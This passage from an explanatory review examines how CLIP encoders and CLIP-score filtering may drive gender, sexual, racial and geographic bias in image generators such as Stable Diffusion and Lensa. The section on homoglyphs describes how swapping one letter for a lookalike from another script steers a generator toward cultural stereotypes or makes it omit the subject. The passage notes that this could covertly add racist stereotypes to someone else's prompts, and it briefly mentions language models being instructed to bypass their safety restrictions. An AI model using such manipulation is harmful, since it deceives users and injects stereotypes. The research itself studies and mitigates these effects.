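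Even if the new encoder did make imitation harder, its training data may not be the reason. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) describes another difference between the versions, in how prompts are padded. In version 1.4, the padding vectors are nearly identical to the end marker's vector, so that vector is in effect repeated many times. The tokenizer in version 2.1 pads with a neutral token instead, and the padding vectors form a separate cluster. The paper links the repetition to memorization, the copying of particular training images. Drawing a recognisable person in a new picture is a different ability, but the repeated vectors might help with that too.

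Changing the encoder did not clearly improve overall quality either. On 10,000 captions from MS-COCO, Zhuang and colleagues measured a slightly worse FID for version 2.1 (19.76) than for version 1.4 (19.04). The difference is small, and FID does not measure how well images match their prompts, but the result does not support the claim of a great improvement.

The release of version 2 did not show whether LAION's new encoder made pictures of people more or less stereotyped. In its model card, Stability AI warns that version 2 "mirrors and exacerbates biases" and attributes this to the English-language data, as it did for version 1, but gives no figures on who appears in the pictures. LAION's encoder could easily fail to recognize a painter's name and still associate "nurse" with women, because these are different things for an encoder to learn.

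### Dependence on unpublished data

However much of the loss the encoder caused, users and Stability AI had relied on a model whose training data they could not inspect. Mostaque said of OpenAI's CLIP that "nobody knew what was in it". Users could discover that Rutkowski's name improved a picture, but neither they nor artists who objected could check OpenAI's data to see whether CLIP had learned from a particular artist's work. Nobody could have listed in advance the names that would stop working without OpenAI's CLIP.

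LAION's data are public, and Mostaque hoped that using them would give Stability AI more control and perhaps let artists opt out. Stability AI lost that advantage the next year, when it used OpenAI's encoder again for part of SDXL.

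## Sexualised associations in CLIP and in generated portraits

In December 2022, many women complained that Lensa, a portrait app built on Stable Diffusion, had returned sexualised pictures of them. The same month, researchers at the University of Washington posted a study that found sexualised associations in most of the CLIP models they tested. Such associations are a good explanation for sexualised pictures from programs that maximise CLIP similarity. They are a much weaker explanation for Lensa's pictures, because the only part of CLIP that Stable Diffusion uses to generate a picture is the text encoder.

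### Clothing and emotion

In *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022) looked for a bias that psychologists call sexual objectification, the treatment of a person as a body or a collection of body parts. People attribute fewer thoughts and emotions to someone they see this way. The researchers tested whether CLIP also associates emotions less with women who are partly undressed.

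The photos came from SOBEM, a research database with 28 photos of each of ten white women. The women are shown from the waist up, looking neutral, angry, sad or happy. They wear a black shirt in half of the photos and only a black bra in the other half. The same women show the same emotions in both halves, so clothing should be the only systematic difference.

An embedding association test compares two groups of images, X and Y, with two sets of texts, A and B. In the test for anger, X is 20 photos of angry women in shirts and Y is 20 photos of the same women without them. Set A contains six phrases such as "angry woman", and set B contains the same phrases without "angry". The researchers put every phrase into five templates, such as "a photo of a", which makes 30 texts per set. For each photo w, the test computes how much closer its embedding is to A than to B:

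$$s(w,A,B) = \text{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

It then subtracts the average score of group Y from that of group X and divides by the standard deviation of all the scores:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x,A,B)-\text{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y,A,B)}{\text{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

To use invented numbers, if the photos with shirts averaged 0.012, those without averaged 0.008 and the standard deviation were 0.005, d would be 0.8. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A tiny difference in similarity can produce a large d, as long as the difference is consistent. With two groups of equal size, d can't go much above 2, because a larger gap between the groups also increases the standard deviation.

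Wolfe and colleagues tested nine CLIP models. Eight were OpenAI's, three with vision transformers (ViT) as image encoders and five with ResNets (RN), an older type of network. The ninth was an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-400M. In the table, the emotion columns cover photos with strong expressions, and the last three columns come from a second test, on women and men at work. An asterisk marks statistical significance (p < 0.05).

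| Model | Anger | Sadness | Happiness | Science | Medicine | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 1.09* | 0.95* | 0.22 | 0.60* | 0.37 | 1.03* |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.26* | 0.51* | 0.68* | 0.11 | 0.79* | 0.76* |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.26 | 0.33 | −1.08* | −0.07 | 1.11* | 0.68* |
| RN50 | 0.70* | 0.44 | −0.24 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 1.20* |
| RN101 | 1.11* | 0.96* | −0.29 | 0.65* | 0.99* | 1.20* |
| RN50x4 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.88* | 1.13* |
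| RN50x16 | 1.26* | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 1.02* | 0.80* |
| RN50x64 | 1.06* | 0.63* | −0.13 | −0.06 | 0.66* | 0.32 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 1.37* | 1.61* | 1.26* | 0.62* | 0.86* | 0.89* |

Seven of the nine models associated anger significantly more with the clothed women, and five did the same for sadness. OpenCLIP had the largest effects for all three emotions, so the result is not limited to models trained on OpenAI's private dataset.

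Happiness doesn't fit the pattern, because the effect was significant and positive in only two models and strongly negative in ViT-L/14, where "happy" went more with the partly clothed women. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that happiness may be the default in online photos, or that "happy" may reflect the viewer's pleasure rather than the woman's feelings. The second suggestion makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because objectification could then explain an effect in either direction.

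The results for anger and sadness could also arise because a bra is unusual clothing for a portrait. CLIP has to fit the whole photo into one vector, so any unusual clothing, such as a diving suit, might leave less room for the facial expression. SOBEM has no photos of women in other unusual clothing, and no comparable database of men exists, so the test can't show whether the effect is specific to women or to sexualised images.

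The researchers used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. When CLIP compared photos of clothed women with texts about their emotions, only the face stood out on average. For partly clothed women, the chest stood out too. Objectification could explain this difference, but so could the unusual clothing.

The effect carries over to programs that use CLIP's image encoder. One such program, Antarctic Captions, uses CLIP to find words that fit a picture, has a language model write captions from those words, and then ranks the captions with CLIP. Wolfe and colleagues generated 1,000 captions per photo. Words for the woman's emotion appeared less than half as often when she was partly clothed, and words for anger appeared less than once per 1,000 captions.

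### Professional women

For the second test, Wolfe and colleagues collected 20 photos each of female and male scientists, doctors and chief executives from Google Images, excluding famous people and anything sexually suggestive. Set A contained descriptions of someone as a sexual partner, and set B contained job titles. A positive d means the women's photos were closer to the sexual descriptions, relative to the job titles, than the men's were.

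The effect was significant in eight models for business, seven for medicine and three for science. In ViT-L/14, the effect size d was 1.11 for medicine and 0.68 for business. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a randomly chosen female doctor would score higher than a randomly chosen male doctor about 83% of the time. For business, it would be about 70%.

But the score is the difference between two similarities, so a gap between women and men in either one can produce the effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a woman's photo has a similarity of 0.18 with the sexual phrases and 0.24 with "doctor", while a man's has 0.18 and 0.26. Her score is −0.06 and his is −0.08, which counts towards a positive d even though the sexual phrases fit both photos equally well. In that case, CLIP would associate women less with medicine, without associating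 them more with sex. We can't tell from the published effect sizes which explanation is right. The photos were also less controlled than those in SOBEM, so differences in pose, age or framing could have contributed.

### From association to generated pictures

Wolfe and colleagues then tested whether image generators sexualise people when the prompt gives no reason to. They gave VQGAN-CLIP and Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompts that stated only a young person's age and gender, generated 100 pictures per prompt and classified them with an automatic detector. The highest share of sexualised pictures for any female prompt was 73% with VQGAN-CLIP and 42% with Stable Diffusion. For male prompts, the share never exceeded 9% with either system.

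Most of the prompts concerned minors, so the researchers did not look at the pictures those prompts produced. They checked the detector on 200 VQGAN-CLIP pictures generated from prompts about 18-year-olds, half of them female. Two of the researchers labelled the pictures before seeing the detector's results. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently raters judge the same items, was 0.86 for the two researchers and the detector together, which indicates good consistency.

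| | Female prompts, sexualised (%) | Male prompts, sexualised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 75 | 9 |
| Second researcher | 88 | 12 |
| Detector | 47 | 3 |

The detector flagged fewer pictures than either researcher, so oversensitivity alone doesn't explain the gap between women and men. But it undercounted sexualised pictures of men proportionally more than those of women. By its count, such pictures were about 16 times as common for women as for men, compared with seven or eight times by the researchers' counts. Consistent with this, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) warns that such classifiers wrongly flag pictures of women more often than pictures of men. The gap in percentage points is therefore more trustworthy here than the ratio.

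VQGAN-CLIP's results are good evidence that CLIP itself contributes to sexualised portraits, because the image model was trained on ImageNet without captions and only CLIP connects the prompt with the picture. The experiment used CLIP ViT-B/32, which had large effects for anger, sadness and business in the association tests.

The case that CLIP is responsible is weaker for Stable Diffusion. It uses the text encoder of ViT-L/14, one of two models with no significant effect for either anger or sadness. The effects for medicine and business were significant, but they measure the similarity between image and text embeddings, and Stable Diffusion generates images without CLIP's image encoder. Its denoiser could also have learned to sexualise women from its training images, which came from LAION with no filter for adult content.

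The check on the detector also covered only VQGAN-CLIP. Stable Diffusion's figures depend partly on its own safety checker, which replaces pictures it classifies as sexual with a black image. Running VQGAN-CLIP with ViT-L/14 in place of ViT-B/32 would show whether pictures optimised for the larger model have the same gap, although it wouldn't isolate the text encoder.

### Evidence from names and faces

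The images that Kazemi and colleagues made by maximising CLIP similarity support a similar conclusion to those from VQGAN-CLIP. As described earlier, a safety checker flagged many more images for the names of female stars than for those of male stars. When the prompt specified that a successful university student was female, many of the images were partly nude, although nothing in the prompt called for nudity. But the checker also flagged images for a map of Africa and for a scientist doing research, so not every flag reflects an association with women.

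Kazemi and colleagues also examined the text encoder on its own, which is more relevant to Stable Diffusion. They ranked 11,913 words by how close each word's embedding was to that of a star's name. For some of the women, the closest words included many sexual terms. The researchers warn that these associations could affect generators that use CLIP to encode prompts, and argue that people trying to stop Stable Diffusion from producing explicit images had overlooked its text encoder as a possible cause.

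The suspicion is plausible, but the word lists are weak evidence for it. Of the words used, 10,000 were common English vocabulary. The rest came from lists of obscenities, insults and body parts, so a random selection would contain about one such word in six. The lists for male stars also contained swear words and a few sexual terms. A count by gender, with the same number of words for each name, would be more convincing. The experiment also used ViT-B/16 rather than Stable Diffusion's encoder and generated no pictures with Stable Diffusion.

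The broader audit in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that sexualised associations depend partly on the body being visible. The researchers compiled So-B-IT, a list of 374 words that could be harmful if a model tied them to one group. They put each word into a short caption, such as "a photo of a bossy person", and used four CLIP models to retrieve the 100 most similar photos from FairFace. The photos show little more than a face, so any association with a caption must come mainly from the face.

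They also computed an association score for each caption c and group G:

$$\text{C-ASC}(c,G)=\frac{\text{mean}_{g\in G}\cos(c,g)-\text{mean}_{g'\notin G}\cos(c,g')}{\text{std}_{u}\cos(c,u)}$$

The denominator is the standard deviation over all the photos. The score uses one caption instead of the difference between two sets of texts, so it avoids the ambiguity in the test on professional women.

In OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, the words most strongly associated with women in their categories included "princess" (1.09), "sassy" (0.71), "pretty" (0.68) and "bossy" (0.60). For men they included "handsome" (1.19), "delivery man" (0.95), "terrorist" (0.75) and "ambitious" (0.53). The category containing "sassy" also included "hypersexual", but that was not its top word for women. CLIP's stereotypes of women are therefore strong even for images that show only faces, but the sexual ones are less prominent.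 This result is only partly reassuring, because a generator often has to draw the body and clothes as well.

The associations also combined gender and race. More than half of the 100 photos OpenCLIP retrieved for "homemaker" showed Indian women, one of 14 combinations of race and gender in FairFace. If all the groups had been equally likely, about seven of the photos would have shown Indian women.

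Stable Diffusion 2 uses the text encoder of an OpenCLIP model like the one Hamidieh and colleagues audited. Of the four models in their audit, OpenCLIP had the most gender bias and the least racial bias. This suggests that replacing OpenAI's encoder with LAION's did not remove gender stereotypes. However, the audit used OpenAI's smaller ViT-B/32 model, and it measured how CLIP ranks photos rather than what Stable Diffusion generates.

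Web captions are a likely source of the associations with occupations. Among LAION-400M captions that contained "nurse" and a gendered pronoun, 69% of the pronouns were female, compared with 26% for "CEO". Hamidieh and colleagues did not trace the sexual associations to captions in the same way.

### Lensa's avatars

Lensa's "Magic Avatars" made the problem visible to millions of people. According to Prisma Labs' *Lensa's Magic Avatars Explained*, the company retrained a copy of Stable Diffusion on 10 to 20 photos of each user, which took about ten minutes. The copy then generated portraits of the user in themes such as "astronaut" or "fairy princess". Users also had to tell the app whether they were male, female or "other".

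Melissa Heikkilä (2022), a reporter for MIT Technology Review, generated 100 avatars of herself. She was topless in 16 and wore very skimpy clothes in sexualised poses in another 14. Her colleagues' avatars showed them as astronauts and warriors. In *'Magic' AI Avatars Are Already Losing Their Charm*, O'Brien (2022) describes a technology executive who bought 350 avatars in three batches. Some showed her topless, although she was fully dressed in every photo she had uploaded.

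Race may have affected the portraits. Heikkilä, who is Asian, got portraits of generic Asian women who looked like anime or video-game characters. Popular Science's *The good and the bad of Lensa's AI portraits* describes a half-Filipina writer whose avatars mostly showed an "ambiguously Asian woman", often with large breasts. The SOBEM photos show only white women, so they can't help explain this.

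Heikkilä also tried telling the app that she was male, and got pictures in which she was clothed, looked assertive and was easier to recognise. Her appearance alone therefore can't explain the sexualised avatars. The gender setting made a large difference, probably because it changed the prompts. Prisma wrote those prompts and kept them private, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the cause was Stable Diffusion's associations with the word "woman" or the themes Prisma chose for women. They couldn't examine the retrained models either, because Prisma deleted each one after use.

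Prisma said that people of all genders could experience "sporadic sexualization" and blamed the training data, which it called "unfiltered internet content". Its chief executive told O'Brien that neither Prisma nor Stability AI "could consciously apply any representation biases". In a Polygon report listed in the AI Incident Database, the company said that "AI is holding a mirror to our society". But classifier-free guidance can make a pattern more common in the generated pictures than in the training data, so the comparison to a mirror is inaccurate.

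In *A.I. is holding a mirror to our society*, Miltner (2024) studied 135 press articles about Lensa and found that reporters mostly accepted the explanation given by Prisma, Lensa's maker. They criticised the pictures but blamed Stable Diffusion and its data almost exclusively, which made the problem look unavoidable. Miltner objects that this closes off discussion of other ways such systems could work. Prisma could choose the themes, the gender setting and whether to check pictures before delivering them. It later added moderation for explicit content.

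The company may well have been right that it never intended the sexualised avatars. In that case the tendency came from Stable Diffusion, but the reports don't show whether Stable Diffusion got it from CLIP, its own training pictures or both.

### Newer generators

Explicit pictures still appear in newer models, though not always in the same pattern. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, which the company Freepik had trained on safe-for-work images. They generated 5,984 pictures of men, women and non-binary people from prompts about appearance. Women and non-binary social media users then rated 1,200 of them. About 22% of the pictures contained explicit content, and the raters judged the non-binary people, rather than the women, to look especially young and sexualised. Prompts with supposedly unattractive features,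 such as a wide nose, led to more explicit pictures for every gender.

Many of the prompts contained flattering or unflattering descriptions, so the 22% is not a default rate. Some pictures were based on longer descriptions by language models, which the researchers had instructed to bypass their safety restrictions. Those descriptions may have added sexual content that the original prompts lacked. Stable Diffusion 3.5 still uses two CLIP text encoders alongside T5, but the study did not test whether removing either CLIP encoder changed the pictures.

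The contrast between women and men was much starker in images from models on CivitAI, a website where users share modified image generators. Wagner and Cetinic prompted the site's ten most downloaded models, along with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, with just "woman" and "man". Most of the women were nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. The researchers started each model from the same random noise, so the images illustrate the difference but don't give a reliable rate for any one model.

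Much of this probably comes from the people who modify the models. Most of the ten are versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL that their makers retrained on pictures they chose. By December 2024, 80% of the images posted to CivitAI were rated above the all-ages level, up from 41% in January 2023. In a sample of about 40,000 images, women outnumbered men by more than six to one. Users who train a model to draw nude women have chosen that objective, but the next person who downloads the model for another purpose and types "woman" inherits it.

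## Geographic and cultural defaults

When a prompt asks only for a woman, a house or a city, the generator fills in the location from what it has learned, and people in most countries find that the result looks little like where they live. CLIP is a plausible cause, since OpenAI built it around English text and advised against using it in other languages. An experiment with swapped letters shows that the text encoder can change the culture a picture depicts. It is less clear that the encoder causes the usual default, because the generators' training images also came mostly with English captions.

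### Changing one letter

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has separate entries for letters that look alike, called homoglyphs. The Latin, Greek and Cyrillic capital A look the same on most screens but have three different numbers. A text encoder works with the numbers, so it treats these letters as different characters.

*Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) replaced single letters in unimportant words with lookalikes from other scripts. DALL-E 2 drew women of various backgrounds for "A photo of an actress". When the "o" in "of" came from the Korean, Arabic or Oriya script (used in eastern India), the faces, clothes and jewellery became stereotypes of the matching culture. When the "A" in "A city in bright sunshine" was Greek, DALL-E 2 drew Greek-looking cities, two of which resembled Athens.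 It tended to draw American flags when "A photo of a flag" was written entirely in Latin letters, and Greek flags when the "A" was Greek.

To measure the effect in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the researchers wrote ten prompts about people, ten about buildings and ten about other things, such as food and clothing. Each had a slot, as in "A small # town". They generated ten pictures with the slot empty and ten with a foreign letter in it, starting from the same random noise. An OpenCLIP model then compared both sets with a text that named the culture, such as "A small Greek town":

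$$\text{Relative Bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{\cos(\tilde x_i,z_i)-\cos(x_i,z_i)}{\cos(x_i,z_i)}$$

Here x<sub>i</sub> is a picture made without the letter, x̃<sub>i</sub> is its counterpart with the letter, and z<sub>i</sub> is the text that names the culture. For example, if the similarity rose from 0.20 to 0.25, the relative bias would be 25%.

All five letters tested had a noticeable effect. The Greek letter mainly changed images of buildings, the Korean and "African" letters strongly affected images of people, and the Arabic letter affected all three groups of prompts. The Cyrillic letter had the weakest effect. The "African" letter, an o with a dot below, also belongs to the Vietnamese alphabet. It made Stable Diffusion's images look African and DALL-E 2's look Vietnamese, so a letter's cultural effect depends on the system.

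In Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses LAION's text encoder, most of the effects were smaller, and those of the Cyrillic and African letters almost disappeared. The Korean letter seemed to have a stronger effect than in version 1.5. The comparison is hard to interpret because Stability AI had also changed the training images. The scoring is also less independent for version 2.1, because it uses the text encoder from the same OpenCLIP model that Struppek and colleagues used for scoring. They had chosen OpenCLIP because version 1.5 uses OpenAI's encoder.

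### Why the effect depends on the encoder

The denoiser receives the prompt only as the encoder's vectors. If changing one letter of the prompt changes the picture while the starting noise stays the same, the vectors must have changed. Showing that they moved towards a particular culture requires more evidence.

Struppek and colleagues used an embedding association test on text alone. For Greek, the test measures how much closer words such as "Athens" and "Crete" are to Greek letters than to Latin ones, compared with words such as "USA" and "Berlin". They ran the same test on M-CLIP, a multilingual version of CLIP with a text encoder trained on about a hundred languages.

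| Script | CLIP (d) | M-CLIP (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Greek | 1.81 | 0.11 |
| Cyrillic | 1.86 | −0.46 |
| Arabic | 1.81 | −0.24 |
| Korean | 1.61 | −0.23 |
| African | 1.07 | 0.40 |

All the effects in CLIP were large and statistically significant, and none in M-CLIP were. (The results name ViT-L/14, Stable Diffusion's encoder, as the CLIP model, while the appendix names the smaller ViT-B/32.)

The researchers also subtracted the embedding of a Latin "o" from that of a foreign letter and added the difference to the embedding of "A man sitting at a table". The prompt stayed in English, but the pictures took on features of the letter's culture.

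Finally, they retrained the encoder to ignore the five letters. They started with two copies of it, kept one (E) frozen and adjusted the other (E′) to minimise

$$L = -\,\text{mean}_{z}\cos\bigl(E(z),E'(z)\bigr)\;-\;\sum_{h}\text{mean}_{z}\cos\bigl(E(z),E'(z\oplus h)\bigr)$$

The first term keeps the vectors for ordinary prompts z where they were, so that the denoiser can still use them. In the second term, z ⊕ h is a prompt in which the foreign letter h replaces a Latin one. Lowering this term gives the altered prompt the same vectors as the original. After 500 training steps, with the denoiser unchanged, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had lost nearly all its relative bias. Image quality hardly changed, with FID going from 17.05 to 17.22.

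The retraining doesn't show whether the effect came from CLIP or the denoiser. A denoiser can't distinguish two prompts with the same vectors, so the effect had to disappear in either case. The denoiser could have learned to draw Greece from captions in its own training data that contained Greek letters. The association test is better evidence about the origin because it doesn't involve a denoiser. It shows that CLIP places Greek letters near "Athens", presumably because captions with Greek letters often come with photos from Greece. The denoiser must still learn what Athens looks like from its training images.

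Retraining also leaves the usual default in place. A prompt with a Greek A now gives the same picture as one with a Latin A, so a request for a flag may well produce an American one. Struppek and colleagues point out that some users might want to keep the effect, since a letter from their own script moves the pictures away from Western culture. Writing "Greek" is a simpler way to get a Greek city, though, and someone who supplies prompts to other people could use letters from other scripts to add racist stereotypes without those people noticing.

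### Pictures with no country in the prompt

Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023), in *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, asked 540 people in 27 countries to rate how well generated pictures matched their surroundings, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("to a great extent"). The pictures showed ten common things: a city, beach, house, festival, road, dress, flag, park, wedding and kitchen. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion each made half. Half the pictures came from prompts such as "high definition image of a house", and half from prompts for "a typical house" in the rater's country. The table shows eight of the countries and the average for all 27.

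| | No country named, both systems | Country named, DALL-E 2 | Country named, Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.56 | 3.51 |
| India | 3.24 | 4.00 | 3.48 |
| Canada | 2.82 | 3.78 | 3.47 |
| United Kingdom | 2.65 | 4.14 | 3.48 |
| Australia | 2.26 | 3.55 | 3.15 |
| Chile | 2.15 | 3.62 | 2.62 |
| Japan | 1.95 | 3.97 | 3.13 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 3.65 | 3.22 |
| Average | 2.39 | 3.78 | 3.19 |

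When the prompt didn't name a country, average scores were above 3 only for the United States and India. The gap was especially large for DALL-E 2's images of houses, which scored 3.95 with raters in the United States and Canada and 2.09 with everyone else.

India scored high despite being neither rich nor Western. Across countries, the scores had almost no correlation with income per person (−0.03) but a fairly strong one with population (0.64). Basu and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain many pictures from populous countries. However, India and the United States, the two most populous countries in the sample, may account for much of the correlation. Japan came second to last even though it has more than 120 million people.

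The default scores are based on few pictures, since each rater saw only two per object from each system. The study also left out most of Africa and much of Asia because it had too few participants from those countries, so the real gap may be larger.

Naming the country in the prompt raised the average score by 1.44 points for DALL-E 2 and 0.75 for Stable Diffusion. Japan's score with DALL-E 2 doubled, from 1.97 to 3.97, so the system could draw Japanese surroundings but didn't unless the prompt named Japan. Part of the increase may have other causes. The longer prompt also added the word "typical". Raters found its pictures more realistic on average, and they said realism had influenced their scores.

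Basu and colleagues also tested whether CLIP could replace the raters. It could detect whether a prompt had named the country. But when choosing the more representative of two pictures, it agreed with the raters only 52.4% of the time, barely better than chance. The homoglyph experiment relied on a similar score, which can show that a letter moved pictures towards what CLIP associates with "Greek", but not that people in Greece would recognise them.

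### Who counts as American

CLIP also associates nationality with race. *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) used 597 portraits of people recruited in the United States, who reported their own race or ethnicity and had neutral expressions.

The researchers compared how close CLIP placed the portraits of each group to certain words and phrases. White people were closer to "we" words, such as "our" and "us", than Asian people (d = 0.46) or Latino people (0.45) were, but White and Black people barely differed (−0.01). "A photo of someone who is patriotic" was closer to White people than to any other group, with effects from 0.28 to 0.62. "A photo of someone who is an immigrant to America" was much closer to Asian people (1.19) and Latino people (1.41) than to White people, and only slightly closer to Black people (0.22). CLIP therefore associates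 Asian and Latino people with foreignness much more than it does Black people, a difference the paper's title does not reflect. The paper's starkest result is from a different model, BLIP, which identified 97% of White people as American but only 3% of Asian people.

Some of CLIP's associations between people and places follow real populations. For each US state, Wolfe and Caliskan picked the portraits closest to "a photo of someone who lives in" that state. The racial mix of these portraits tracked the census fairly well (R² = 0.74). But Asian and Black people were generally over-represented and White people under-represented, so population shares alone don't explain the link between "American" and White.

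They then gave each portrait to VQGAN-CLIP as the starting picture, with the prompt "an American person", and tracked skin tone by measuring the brightness of a small patch of forehead. After 80 rounds, brightness had risen by an average of 35% for Black people, 20% for Latino people, 16% for White people and 13% for Asian people. Later rounds added American flags, bald eagles and long blonde hair.

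The flags and eagles clearly came from the prompt. The lighter skin is harder to attribute. It also appeared in portraits of White people, and the paper reports no comparison with a neutral prompt such as "a person", so the program might brighten faces whatever the prompt. The image generator was also trained on WikiArt paintings, many of them European, and may itself have been biased toward pale skin. Even so, skin lightened much more in portraits of Black people, which suggests that CLIP associates being American with light skin.

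A default can also arise when the prompt names no country. *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) describes a test in which CLIP could label each photo either "a photo of a person" or with a race or ethnicity. CLIP chose the plain label for 47.9% of White people and for at most 5.0% of people in each of the other groups listed, including Black, East Asian and Indian people. One possible reason, as in the FairFace test, is that captions seldom mention that someone is White. A program that maximises an image's similarity to "a person" could therefore favour images of White people.

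### Is the English-language encoder to blame?

*Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan, 2022) connects CLIP's racial associations with its training on English text. OpenAI gathered that text using a search list that included every word appearing at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, so a picture of a Japanese kitchen with a Japanese caption was unlikely to be included in the dataset.

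That explains how CLIP could have acquired an American default. As with nurses, though, Stable Diffusion's denoiser could have learned the same default from its own training images, which came from LAION with English captions. (CLIP may also have affected which regions appear in those images, because LAION used it as a filter.)

The ratings by country fit both explanations. Five of the six countries that scored highest on prompts naming no country have English as a main or official language: the United States, India, Canada, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Brazil is the exception. But Australia and New Zealand scored below average, so sharing a language with the captions isn't enough for a high score.

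*Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAGBIG, a benchmark of 3,630 prompts about 150 occupations and 20 adjectives in nine languages. The paper uses it to test five multilingual generators: AltDiffusion, MultiFusion, MuLan, CogView4 and Lumina2. Some of these use text encoders from the CLIP family, including AltCLIP, a CLIP model with a new language encoder. Others use Gemma 2 or mT5, language models trained only on text.

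For each prompt, the researchers generated 100 portraits, had a classifier sort them by perceived gender and computed the mean absolute deviation from an even split:

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\bigl|P(x)-0.5\bigr|$$

P(x) is the share of women in the pictures for prompt x, and X is the set of prompts. If every picture for every occupation showed the same gender, the MAD would be 0.5. It would be about 0.04 if a coin toss decided each person's gender, because 100 tosses rarely give exactly 50 heads.

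All five generators showed bias well above chance across the benchmark. The size of the bias varied between languages, but not in line with their grammar. Images were skewed even for prompts in Chinese and Korean, which have no grammatical gender. AltDiffusion had the weakest bias for occupations, but this does not show that its encoder was responsible, since the generators also differ in design, size and training.

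These results count against the idea that stereotypes come only from English-language CLIP encoders. They are much weaker evidence about geography, which MAGBIG doesn't measure. Its most relevant evidence is a set of sample pictures of accountants from MultiFusion and AltDiffusion, most of them White men whether the prompt was in English, German, Italian, French or Spanish. These are all European languages, so a White accountant is a less surprising default than it would be for a prompt in Korean.

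Friedrich and colleagues think the training data is likely a major source of the bias and that CLIP adds to it in systems that use it. Researchers could test this directly for geography by training two generators on the same images, one with CLIP and one with a text-only or multilingual encoder, and prompting both for houses and kitchens without naming a country. Raters like those in the 27-country study could then score the pictures. An automatic measure of geographical diversity, such as the one proposed in *GeoDiv* (2026), might also work. If both generators produced American kitchens, the training images would be the more likely cause.

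### Prompts misunderstood and prompts stereotyped

A generator can fail a user who writes in Arabic because it can't interpret the prompt, or because it interprets the prompt correctly and draws a stereotype. These failures can have opposite effects on a bias score, because a generator can't apply a stereotype about nurses if it can't interpret the word for "nurse". In languages that a generator had not been trained on, Friedrich and colleagues found apparently fair MAD scores, close to the coin-toss level, but the pictures often had nothing to do with the prompt. Getting 100 faces sometimes took thousands of attempts.

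One tested remedy was to replace job titles with neutral descriptions, such as "a person who manages finances for others as a profession". This lowered the bias on average but did not remove it, and it made the prompts harder for the models to follow. In MultiFusion, the median number of attempts needed to produce 100 faces rose from 109 to 122. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the model representing the occupation less accurately.

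A tester can check whether a generator can interpret a prompt correctly by stating the missing detail. When Friedrich and colleagues used the feminine form of job titles, the generators drew almost only women, including for jobs they otherwise gave to men. Since the generators could handle both the job and the gender, the male default was a stereotype. Translating one word also changed the apparent gender of the person MultiFusion drew. From the same starting noise, the English "doctor" and the German "Doktor" produced otherwise nearly identical pictures. The German word is grammatically masculine but can refer to a doctor of any gender.

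A single letter from another script can make an image generator leave out the subject of a prompt or add a cultural stereotype. Struppek and colleagues replaced the "B" of "Ben" in "Big Ben in the rain" with a Cyrillic look-alike, and DALL-E 2 drew rainy places without Big Ben because the altered name no longer worked as a name. When the letter was in a less important word, such as "of", DALL-E 2 could still draw the subject, but the letter added a cultural stereotype. Training an encoder on more languages should help with missing subjects, and M-CLIP's results suggest that it may also reduce stereotyping.

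It would not help with a stereotype attached to a word the encoder already knows. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* compares pictures of "an African man standing next to a house" and "an American man standing next to a house". The African man's house was in much worse condition. When the prompt included both men, the house looked more like the American's. The prompts were in plain English and did not mention the state of the house.

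## Choosing training data, settings and models by CLIP score

CLIP can shape a generator without being part of it. Developers have used CLIP scores to select training images, choose how strongly a generator should follow its prompt, and rank models and the images they generate.

### The similarity threshold

LAION collected its image-text pairs from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. The text for each image was its alt text, which website owners are supposed to write for people who can't see the image. Much of it is useless for training. *Who's in and who's out?*, an audit of CLIP filtering by Rachel Hong and colleagues, cites a survey of the million most popular websites in which 10.9% of the alt texts on home pages, such as "blank", described nothing.

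LAION filtered these pairs with CLIP, keeping those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for LAION-2B-en. For LAION-5B as a whole, filtering reduced about 50 billion pairs to 5.86 billion. DataComp, a later benchmark for comparing ways of filtering data, keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest similarity. The resulting threshold is 0.281 with CLIP ViT-B/32 but 0.243 with ViT-L/14, so a threshold is hard to interpret without knowing which CLIP model was used.

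The developers of these datasets judged a threshold by training new CLIP models on the filtered data and testing them on tasks such as image classification. Stable Diffusion could therefore learn only from images that passed a filter tuned for classifiers.

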